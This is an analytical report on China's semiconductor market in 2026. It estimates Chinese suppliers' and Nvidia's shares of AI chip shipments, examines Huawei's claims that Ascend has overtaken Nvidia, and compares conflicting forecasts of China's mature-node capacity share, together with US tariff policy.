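The five named Chinese suppliers add up to 47%. IDC tracks six more, which the last row groups with AMD and any other foreign supplier. If AMD kept the 4% it had in 2025, the Chinese total was about 62%. IDC put the Chinese share for 2025 at nearly 41%, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Chinese suppliers therefore probably gained a majority of their home market, measured in units, in the first half of 2026.

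Domestic chips' share of computing power depends on which chips Nvidia sold. IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34% market share, or whether they included the B200 and B300, according to Ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Few can have been licensed H200s. Luo's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that these brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. One percent of that revenue, which was $89 billion, is $890 million, or about 30,000 chips at $30,000 each.

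The five named Chinese suppliers shipped roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents, if Huawei's chips had the average performance that Epoch AI expects for 2026 and the other suppliers' chips matched ChinaTalk's averages. The next table compares that with Nvidia's 678,000 chips under four extreme assumptions.

| If all of Nvidia's chips were | H100-equivalents | Share of the five Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
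| H20s | 100,000 | 80% |
| Cards just under the US limit | 200,000 | 67% |
| H200s | 680,000 | 37% |
| Blackwells | 1.7 million | 19% |

The same five suppliers have 58% of the combined total by units. The first two rows are probably closest to the truth, because Nvidia could sell such chips without a licence or had sold them to distributors earlier. But if just a tenth of Nvidia's chips were smuggled Blackwells and the rest were H20s, the Chinese share of computing power would fall from 80% to about 60%.

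Chinese suppliers therefore seem likely to have provided most of the new computing power installed in China in early 2026. That is a real change, though much of it is due to the weakness of the chips Nvidia was still allowed to sell. However, if Nvidia's chips were mostly H20s, their combined memory bandwidth was almost twice that of Huawei's.

A majority of shipments does not mean a majority of the most demanding work. Li (2026) makes that distinction in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, and the traces of Nvidia chips in the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are consistent with it.

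### From 34% to zero

Other estimates of Nvidia's share in 2026 are far below IDC's:

- Bernstein forecast about 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).
- TrendForce forecast in June that all foreign suppliers together would have 21% of the market for AI servers, as Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Chinese chip companies would have 56%, and chips that internet companies design for themselves 23%.
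- By August, TrendForce expected Chinese chips to capture 90% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware.
- In May, Jensen Huang put Nvidia's share at zero.

These estimates cannot all describe the same thing. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing in China after June, its 678,000 chips would be 8% of the year's total only if Chinese companies received 8.5 million AI chips in 2026. IDC counted 4 million in 2025 and expects growth of 19%, according to AdValorem. That would make about 4.8 million in 2026, and Nvidia's first-half shipments alone are 14% of that. If it shipped as many again in the second half, its share would be 28%.

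If IDC's count is right, Bernstein's forecast and TrendForce's 90% overstate Chinese suppliers' share of all units. They may still be right for a narrower category of chips. TrendForce's August report forecast growth of more than 83% in Chinese shipments of "high-end" AI chips, and excluding Nvidia's weaker cards would raise Chinese suppliers' share. Bernstein's forecast also dates from early in the year and may have assumed that Nvidia would be shut out almost completely. Even for 2025, Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 40% and IDC put it at 55%.

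Huang's zero is best understood as a statement about official sales of advanced chips.

Estimates by value favour Chinese suppliers too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese suppliers will sell about $21 billion of AI chips this year and supply 86% of a $67 billion market in 2030, or about $58 billion, almost three times as much. But sales value can overstate growth in computing power when prices rise, as they have recently. If Huawei sells the same number of chips at prices a third higher, its revenue rises by a third but it supplies no more computing power.

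### Huawei's claim to have passed Nvidia

At a press session during Huawei Connect on 17 September, reporters asked Eric Xu about Ascend's share in China. Xu said Nvidia's share was hard to measure, but that on the data Huawei could count, Ascend "should" already have overtaken it. He gave no figure, period or method. Huawei (2026) released an English summary of the session on 30 September, and Jiemian's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* has a Chinese transcript.

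IDC's count put Nvidia about 100,000 chips ahead of Huawei in the first half. Xu could still have been right in September, because Huawei's shipments were growing fast while Nvidia's were falling, and Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia over the summer. Huawei also has no good way to count chips that reach China unofficially. By computing power, Huawei was probably ahead already, since its 572,000 chips equal about 340,000 H100s, more than Nvidia's total in either of the first two rows of the table above. Xu's hedged statement is plausible, but it adds little evidence to IDC's count.

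Some coverage presented forecasts as results. Kuai Keji's *昇腾成市场首选！* (2026) reported that Ascend had already reached 50% of the Chinese market, against 8% for Nvidia, but those are Bernstein's forecasts for the whole year. IDC's count for the first half was 28% for Ascend and 34% for Nvidia.

### How much of the gain came from blocking Nvidia

According to IDC, China received an average of about 2 million AI chips per half-year in 2025, including 1.1 million from Nvidia and 406,000 from Huawei. The total was almost the same in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia shipped about 420,000 fewer chips. Huawei shipped 166,000 more, and smaller suppliers made up the rest of Nvidia's decline.

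Suppose Nvidia had kept shipping 1.1 million chips per half-year and everyone else had shipped what they did:

- total: 2.01 million − 0.68 million + 1.1 million = 2.43 million
- Huawei's share: 572,000 ÷ 2.43 million = 23.5%

Huawei's share actually rose from 20.3% to 28.5%. On this calculation, about three points of the increase came from selling more Ascends and about five from Nvidia's decline. Holding Huawei's sales constant is reasonable because the company could already sell every chip it made. The same assumption is less safe for smaller suppliers, since some of their customers might have preferred Nvidia.

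US export limits, Beijing's promotion of local chips and the need for Chinese buyers to get import approval all held Nvidia back, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Beijing's pressure began well before the H200 was on offer. In September 2025 the government was pushing technology companies to stop buying the chips Nvidia had designed for China, according to The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025), and it banned some of those chips outright, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025).

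A complete ban would have made the percentages look even better. If Nvidia had shipped nothing in the first half of 2026, Huawei's share would have been 43% with no increase in Ascend shipments. Chinese chipmakers' combined share would have been about 94%, assuming AMD kept its 2025 share. That would have exceeded the 90% TrendForce expects, but China would have received a third fewer AI chips.

### More orders than chips

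Xu told reporters that Ascend was far from meeting demand in China and that supply now limited its sales. He said Huawei was delivering whatever it could produce and wanted its suppliers to expand faster. He expected global supply and demand for AI hardware to balance in about 2029, and somewhat later in China.

Xu also said the 950PR was not yet on the market in large volumes, and the 950DT systems would ship at scale only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. This casts some doubt on the reported plan to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026. To reach 1.5 million chips of all types, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more than IDC counted in the first half.

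Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that by late August the older 910C had sold out and domestic chips could not fully replace the H200. Prices also suggest that supply was short. Luo cites a September Reuters report that quotes for a 950DT card had passed 250,000 yuan (about $38,000), close to the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's much faster B300. These were initial quotes, so customers may have paid less.

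Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said on 29 September that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up with demand, and that Huawei's phones and Ascend chips both needed their output. Customers are turning to smaller suppliers. Reuters reported that Iluvatar CoreX doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year, partly by giving up chips it had meant to use itself.

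### Ascend sales abroad

Huawei exports few Ascend chips because it has so many unfilled orders at home. Xu said the company had no plan for a general expansion abroad and had supplied very small quantities to a few countries. When asked about reports that Malaysia might build a national AI system on the 910C, he said Chinese customers came first. Tom's Hardware has also reported a plan to sell Atlas systems in South Korea, and TechNode reported that overseas customers can rent Ascend 950 systems through Huawei Cloud.

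Foreign buyers face a legal risk as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with US technology.

Exports could become a better test of Huawei's chips than its market share in China, because many foreign customers are free to choose Nvidia. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the chairman of Huawei's supervisory board told new employees the company's goal in computing was to become Nvidia. For now, though, Xu says Huawei's overseas supply is for customers who cannot get other chips or who insist on a second supplier.

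## Reading the forecasts of China's mature-node share in 2027

China is far stronger in mature-node chips than in AI accelerators. Forecasts put its share of the world's mature-node capacity in 2027 at 31% to 39%, depending on what the forecaster counted. The factories counted mostly make chips for cars, screens and power supplies, though people often cite these figures in arguments about the AI race.

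### What mature-node chips do

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body for American chipmakers, lists typical products:

- microcontrollers, small processors that each run one part of a car or appliance
- display drivers, which control the pixels on a screen
- power-management chips, which regulate the voltage that other chips receive
- image, fingerprint and motion sensors
- discretes, which are single components such as diodes and power transistors.

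Many of these products would gain little from smaller transistors, and an old factory whose equipment is already paid for can make them cheaply. In 2023 mature-node chips made up about 88% of all chips sold but only 40% of revenue.

Mature-node lines cannot make the compute dies of leading AI accelerators. TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023) put China's share of foundry capacity at 16 nm and below at 8% in 2023.

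By the association's count, factories in China could process about 3 million mature wafers a month in 2023. Huawei's Ascends need perhaps 5,000 wafers a month in 2026, one six-hundredth as many. Those wafers are advanced ones, so China could double its mature capacity without producing more Ascends.

AI servers need many mature chips, especially for power. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026) also lists the controllers that operators use to manage servers remotely and the photonic chips in some optical links. Mature-node factories can also make parts of the AI chip package, such as silicon interposers and tiny capacitors, according to Liang's *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* (2026). A shortage of such parts could delay a server, but plenty of them doesn't make up for missing compute dies or HBM.

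### The published forecasts

TrendForce's *China’s Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (October 2023) contains the lower of the firm's two forecasts for 2027. The higher one, 39%, appeared two months later in the release that put China's share of advanced capacity at 8%. TrendForce's *Mature Process Capacity to Grow 6% in 2025; Chinese Foundries Lead Expansion* (2024) gives a narrower count.

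Several other organizations have published figures:

- SEMI, the trade association for makers of chip equipment and materials, forecast China's share of all capacity on 12-inch wafers. The Semiconductor Industry Association used SEMI's factory data for its own count of mature capacity.
- The US government's figure, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, covers only new capacity.
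- The trade newspaper DIGITIMES looked at a single node, as Liang, in *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*, reported.
- The research firm Yole forecast total foundry capacity, according to Notebookcheck's *China’s foundry capacity set to hit 30 percent by 2030*.
- SEMI China's president, Lily Feng, gave a forecast for 22 to 40 nm in Reuters' *China's Chipmaking Capacity Strained by Accelerating AI Boom* (2026).

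| Published | Source | Nodes | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | SEMI | all | 12-inch capacity | 22% in 2022, 25% in 2026 |
| October 2023 | TrendForce | 28 nm and older | foundries | 29% in 2023, 33% in 2027 |
| December 2023 | TrendForce | 28 nm and older | foundries | 39% in 2027 |
| December 2023 | TrendForce | all | foundries | 26% in 2023 |
| October 2024 | TrendForce | 28 nm and older | Chinese companies among the ten largest foundries | over 25% at the end of 2025 |
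| December 2024 | Bureau of Industry and Security | mature | new capacity only | almost half over three to five years |
| February 2025 | Semiconductor Industry Association | 28 nm and older | all chipmakers, by location | 19% in 2015, 33% in 2023 |
| May 2025 | Liang | 28 nm | foundries | 31% in 2027 |
| July 2025 | Yole, via Notebookcheck | all | foundries | 21% in 2025, 30% in 2030 |
| March 2026 | SEMI China, via Reuters | 22–40 nm | capacity in China | 37% in 2026, 42% in 2028 |

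Some of these numbers would contradict each other if they measured the same thing. TrendForce forecast 33% for 2027, the same figure the Semiconductor Industry Association found for 2023. Yole's 21% of all foundry capacity in 2025 is lower than TrendForce's 26% for 2023, although China kept building factories between those years.

### How 33% became 39%

TrendForce raised its 2027 forecast from 33% to 39% within two months without giving a reason. Its other figures suggest that the increase came more from a change in what it counted than from an expectation that China would grow faster.

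In October the firm said that mature and advanced capacity worldwide had a ratio of about 7 to 3. In December it gave China 26% of all foundry capacity and 8% of advanced capacity. Together, these figures imply China's mature share in 2023:

(26% − 0.3 × 8%) ÷ 0.7 = 34%

The October release had put China's 2023 share of mature-node capacity at 29%. About five of the six percentage points between the two forecasts for 2027 therefore come from their different figures for 2023. The expected growth from 2023 to 2027 hardly changed, from four points to five.

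Taiwan's share fell while China's rose. TrendForce put Taiwan at 49% of mature capacity in October, and the same calculation with the December figures gives 37%. A wider survey that added many small Chinese foundries would explain both changes. A separate TrendForce article mentions the 33% forecast right after a figure for the ten largest foundries, which suggests that the October count covered mainly large companies, but TrendForce has not confirmed this.

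TrendForce's October 2024 forecast of just over 25% at the end of 2025 counted only the Chinese companies among the ten largest foundries. It left out China's smaller foundries and any foreign-owned factories in the country. The forecast is well below the 29% TrendForce had reported for 2023, but it can't mean that China's share was falling, because Chinese foundries were growing faster than their rivals.

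### Why the counts differ

Chinese companies' share of production varies across mature nodes. *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity* (Ebrahimi, 2024) cites estimates that they had 27% of production at 28–65 nm and 20% at 90–180 nm. A forecast for 22–40 nm, where China is expanding fastest, will therefore give it a higher share than one for everything at 28 nm and older. Some writers also use "mature" loosely. Notebookcheck applies it to everything from 8 to 45 nm, which would include SMIC's 14 nm process.

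Counting chips by factory location gives a different result from counting them by factory ownership, as it did for China's self-sufficiency in 2020. In its survey of American companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security found that products accounting for 66% of sales probably contained at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. When it added foreign-owned factories in China, the figure rose to 84%.

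Counting only foundries leaves out companies that manufacture their own designs, such as Texas Instruments. These companies own about 86% of mature capacity in the United States, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, and foundries own the other 14%. The United States has 12% of the world's mature capacity across all chipmakers, so its foundries account for less than 2% of the world total (12% × 14%).

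Capacity is the number of wafers a factory could process, which says little about what it sells. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC $40.2 billion of revenue and 72.5% of the market, so the whole market was about $55 billion that quarter. China's three largest foundries earned:

- SMIC: $3.0 billion
- Hua Hong: $1.27 billion
- Nexchip: $0.45 billion

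The Chinese companies earn 8.5% of foundry revenue worldwide, far below any estimate of China's share of capacity. Most of the difference comes from TSMC's expensive advanced chips. Without TSMC, the Chinese companies' share of revenue rises to 31%.

Wafer size can also distort capacity totals. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so analysts have to convert one size to the other before adding them up. SEMI's 2023 forecast avoids the problem by leaving out 8-inch factories, which make many of the world's power chips.

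### A worked example

Suppose the world's mature factories can process a million wafers a month, divided like this:

| Thousand wafers a month | Chinese-owned, in China | Foreign-owned, in China | Outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries | 200 | 50 | 350 |
| Companies making their own chips | 50 | 30 | 320 |

China's share could then be any of these:

- all chipmakers, by location: 330 ÷ 1,000 = 33%
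- all chipmakers, by ownership: 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25%
- foundries, by location: 250 ÷ 600 = 42%
- foundries, by ownership: 200 ÷ 600 = 33%

Two analysts could both report 33% and mean different factories. A third could report 42% without expecting any faster growth.

If Chinese-owned foundries run at 90% of capacity and all other foundries at 75%, the Chinese companies' share of foundry output is 37.5%, or 180,000 of 480,000 wafers. If their wafers also sell for 10% less than the others, their share of revenue is 35%.

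### Checking the forecasts against 2026

By May 2026, Chinese foundries accounted for nearly 70% of the growth in 12-inch mature capacity, according to TrendForce. This is a share of new capacity, not of the world's total mature capacity. How much it raises China's total share depends on how fast capacity is growing.

TrendForce (2024) expected mature capacity to grow by 6% in 2025, with about 70% of the increase from Chinese foundries. If China starts with 29 of every 100 units of capacity, the world adds 6 and China gets 4.2 of them:

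(29 + 4.2) ÷ 106 = 31.3%

At that pace, China's share would rise from 29% in 2023 to about 37.5% in 2027. Starting from the 34% implied by the December 2023 figures, it would reach about 41%. The original forecast of 33% now looks too low even by its own count, while 39% looks reasonable for the wider count.

SEMI's data on all chipmakers lead to a similar range. Mature capacity in China grew by 12.1% a year from 2015 to 2023, compared with less than 2% elsewhere. If both rates continued, China's share would rise from 33% in 2023 to about 42% in 2027. TechInsights' *Semi capacity in China to grow 40% in next 5 years* forecasts slower growth of 7% a year in Chinese- and foreign-owned factories of all kinds. If China's mature capacity grew at that rate, its share in 2027 would be about 38%.

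Factories in China therefore seem more likely to have a share of around 40% in 2027 than 33%. Chinese companies among the ten largest foundries would have closer to 30% if they started from 25% at the end of 2025 and gained about two points a year. The DIGITIMES forecast of 31% at 28 nm is close to that, but the match is partly a coincidence because the forecast covers a narrower range of nodes.

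The new capacity is spread over many sites. Liang lists SMIC factories in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Xiqing, the second phase of Hua Hong's 12-inch factory in Wuxi, and Nexchip's N3 plant. In March 2026 Nexchip finished developing a 28 nm logic process and outlined plans for another factory, which would process 55,000 wafers a month at 40 and 28 nm, according to TrendForce.

Based on the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2023 figures, one factory of that size would raise China's share by about 0.4 percentage points. Raising the share from 33% to 39% would take about 15 such factories, if no other country built any.

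China's share can also rise because chipmakers elsewhere cut capacity. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung have been cutting 8-inch capacity since the second half of 2025, and Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, expected the world's 8-inch capacity to fall by about 3% in 2026. TSMC also plans to reduce its 12-inch mature capacity over one to three years. A rise in China's share in 2027 will partly reflect these cuts.

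### The case that China will flood the market

Many American officials and chipmakers fear that China will build more mature capacity than the world needs, sell the surplus cheaply and drive foreign factories out of business. In *China's IC Market Flooding*, an analysis for the research firm TechInsights, Hutcheson compares this with the 1980s, when subsidized Japanese memory makers wiped out most American and European production. Hutcheson notes that average chip prices in China fell by more than 10% in 2024 and that the world's mature factories were running well below 80% of capacity.

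The price fall is good evidence of a glut in China that year. Hutcheson's contrast with the rest of the world, where average prices rose by over 50%, is weaker evidence. Those averages cover all chips, and growing sales of expensive AI processors would raise them even if mature-chip prices did not rise. Hutcheson also says China's capacity could meet almost all demand for mature chips. If that means world demand, it is hard to reconcile with SEMI's data. At 80% utilization, the world used about 6.8 million mature wafers a month in 2023, and China could have made at most 44% of them.

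Spending by Chinese foundries supports the flooding argument better. They invested 112% of their revenue in factories and equipment, compared with 33% for foundries elsewhere excluding TSMC, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Response to USTR Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2025). Companies need outside funding to keep spending more than they earn, and the association estimates China's direct state support for chips at more than $100 billion. This funding at least partly explains the lower prices at Chinese-owned foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that 72% of comparable wafers were cheaper there, and that the median price was 10% lower.

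The US Trade Representative (USTR) opened a case on Chinese chips on 23 December 2024 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 allows tariffs against foreign practices that the USTR finds unreasonable. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the focus as mature chips in critical industries such as cars, defence and medical devices. The case was the third under Section 301 against China since 2018.

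Exactly a year later, in its *Notice of Action* (2025), USTR found that China's drive for dominance in chips was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It reasoned that Chinese companies have to follow state plans, that they can meet the plans' market-share targets only by displacing foreign firms, and that the resulting dependence on China gives Beijing a means of coercion. As an example of coercion, it cited China's restrictions on exports of gallium and other minerals used in chipmaking.

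The new tariff started at 0% and is due to rise on 23 June 2027. USTR must announce the new rate at least 30 days before then, and it will be added to an existing 50% tariff. Although the case began with mature chips, the tariff has no node limit. It covers processors, memory, amplifiers and transistors, along with blank wafers and the purified silicon they are made from.

### The case that China is replacing imports

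Ebrahimi, writing for the French institute Ifri, argues that Chinese factories will mostly serve Chinese customers. The main evidence is SMIC's sales to customers in China, which rose from 47% of its revenue in 2017 to 80% in 2023, while North America's share fell from 40% to 16%. One unpublished industry study estimated that factories in China could meet 37% of Chinese demand in 2020 and about 90% by 2030.

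On this view, foreign chipmakers lose their Chinese customers first. They then offer the chips they would have sold in China to buyers elsewhere, and prices fall in Europe and America even without a large increase in Chinese exports. The memo's summary says that prices may rise, but this is apparently a mistake, since the memo's argument depends on a surplus. European chipmakers are especially exposed because nearly all of them make mature chips.

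The two sides therefore disagree less about prices than about how the pressure reaches foreign companies. This matters for policy because a tariff on Chinese chips does not address Western chips that China has stopped buying or Chinese chips that arrive inside finished products. Ebrahimi suggests that trade measures on the finished products might work better but says the idea needs more study.

Ebrahimi argues in the memo that 17 major Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and Hua Hong, may struggle to expand fast enough because they spent only $1.7 billion on factories and equipment in 2023, or 8% of their revenue. This part of the case is weak because the spending figure can't be reconciled with the Semiconductor Industry Association's ratio of 112%. SMIC alone had revenue of $7.2 billion in 2022, so at anything close to that ratio it would have spent several times Ebrahimi's total. The expansion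 since then also suggests that Ebrahimi's figure is much too low.

SMIC's sales by region are also an imperfect guide to where its chips end up, because a Chinese company can buy a chip from SMIC and export it inside a washing machine. Ebrahimi accepts this and expects Chinese chips to become more common in the world's supply chains.

### What prices and orders show so far

The data for 2025 and 2026 do not yet show a glut of mature-node chips. TrendForce had expected the ten largest foundries to run their mature lines at just over 75% of capacity in 2025, with prices under pressure. In 2026 their 8-inch lines are running at nearly 90%, up from about 80% the year before, and some foundries have raised wafer prices by as much as 10%, according to Zeng.

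In December 2023 TrendForce named the Taiwanese foundry Vanguard as the company likely to suffer most from Chinese price competition, because its products overlapped so much with those of Chinese foundries. But Vanguard's revenue grew by 13.8% in the second quarter of 2026 alone. *Vanguard International Semiconductor sees AI demand lift mature-node prices through 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company expects mature capacity to remain in short supply through 2027.

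TSMC has told several chip designers that it will charge more for mature wafers from January 2027, according to Taiwanese media cited in TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026). TrendForce expects prices for 12-inch mature wafers to keep rising into 2027, according to Yicai's *AI零部件产能排挤、大厂减产加剧，预估晶圆代工成熟制程涨价效应延伸至2027年* (2026).

But the shortage could be temporary. Makers of televisions, PCs and notebooks have been buying chips early because they fear higher prices, according to TrendForce's September report. Once their warehouses are full, their orders may drop just as new Chinese factories open. Demand for power chips in AI servers looks more durable, although it depends on data-centre construction keeping its current pace. Strong prices in 2026 therefore count against the claim that a glut was imminent, but they don't rule one out for 2028.

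Ebrahimi's argument about who buys the chips has held up better. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) writes that Chinese foundries filled their factories and raised prices in the first half of 2026 largely because of Chinese customers. Hsiao adds that these results do not close China's gap in lithography, high-end measuring equipment or the most advanced nodes.

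Some other orders have moved to China. Taiwanese foundries are using more of their lines for power chips, so customers for display drivers and image sensors are turning to Chinese foundries, where supply and prices are more stable. Nexchip, which specializes in both products, was short of capacity by May. The shift could leave buyers more dependent on China, as USTR fears, even though no surplus of cheap chips has forced their suppliers out.

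Direct American use of Chinese-made chips was still small in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 survey. Chips from Chinese-owned foundries made up 2.8% of the chips in the surveyed companies' products and 1.3% of their value. American or European companies had designed nearly all of these chips and hired a Chinese foundry to make them. These shares may be somewhat low, because 44% of the surveyed companies could not tell whether their products contained any such chips.

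Later customs data can't fully show whether the forecasts were right. The customs codes in USTR's notice sort integrated circuits by function, such as memory or amplifiers, not by process node. A rise in China's chip exports could therefore come from CXMT's memory rather than SMIC's 28 nm lines. Repeating the 2024 survey would be a better test, since it covered what was inside companies' products.

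If Vanguard and TrendForce are right about prices, the June 2027 tariff increase will take effect during a shortage. It would then raise costs for American buyers when few foundries outside China have spare capacity.
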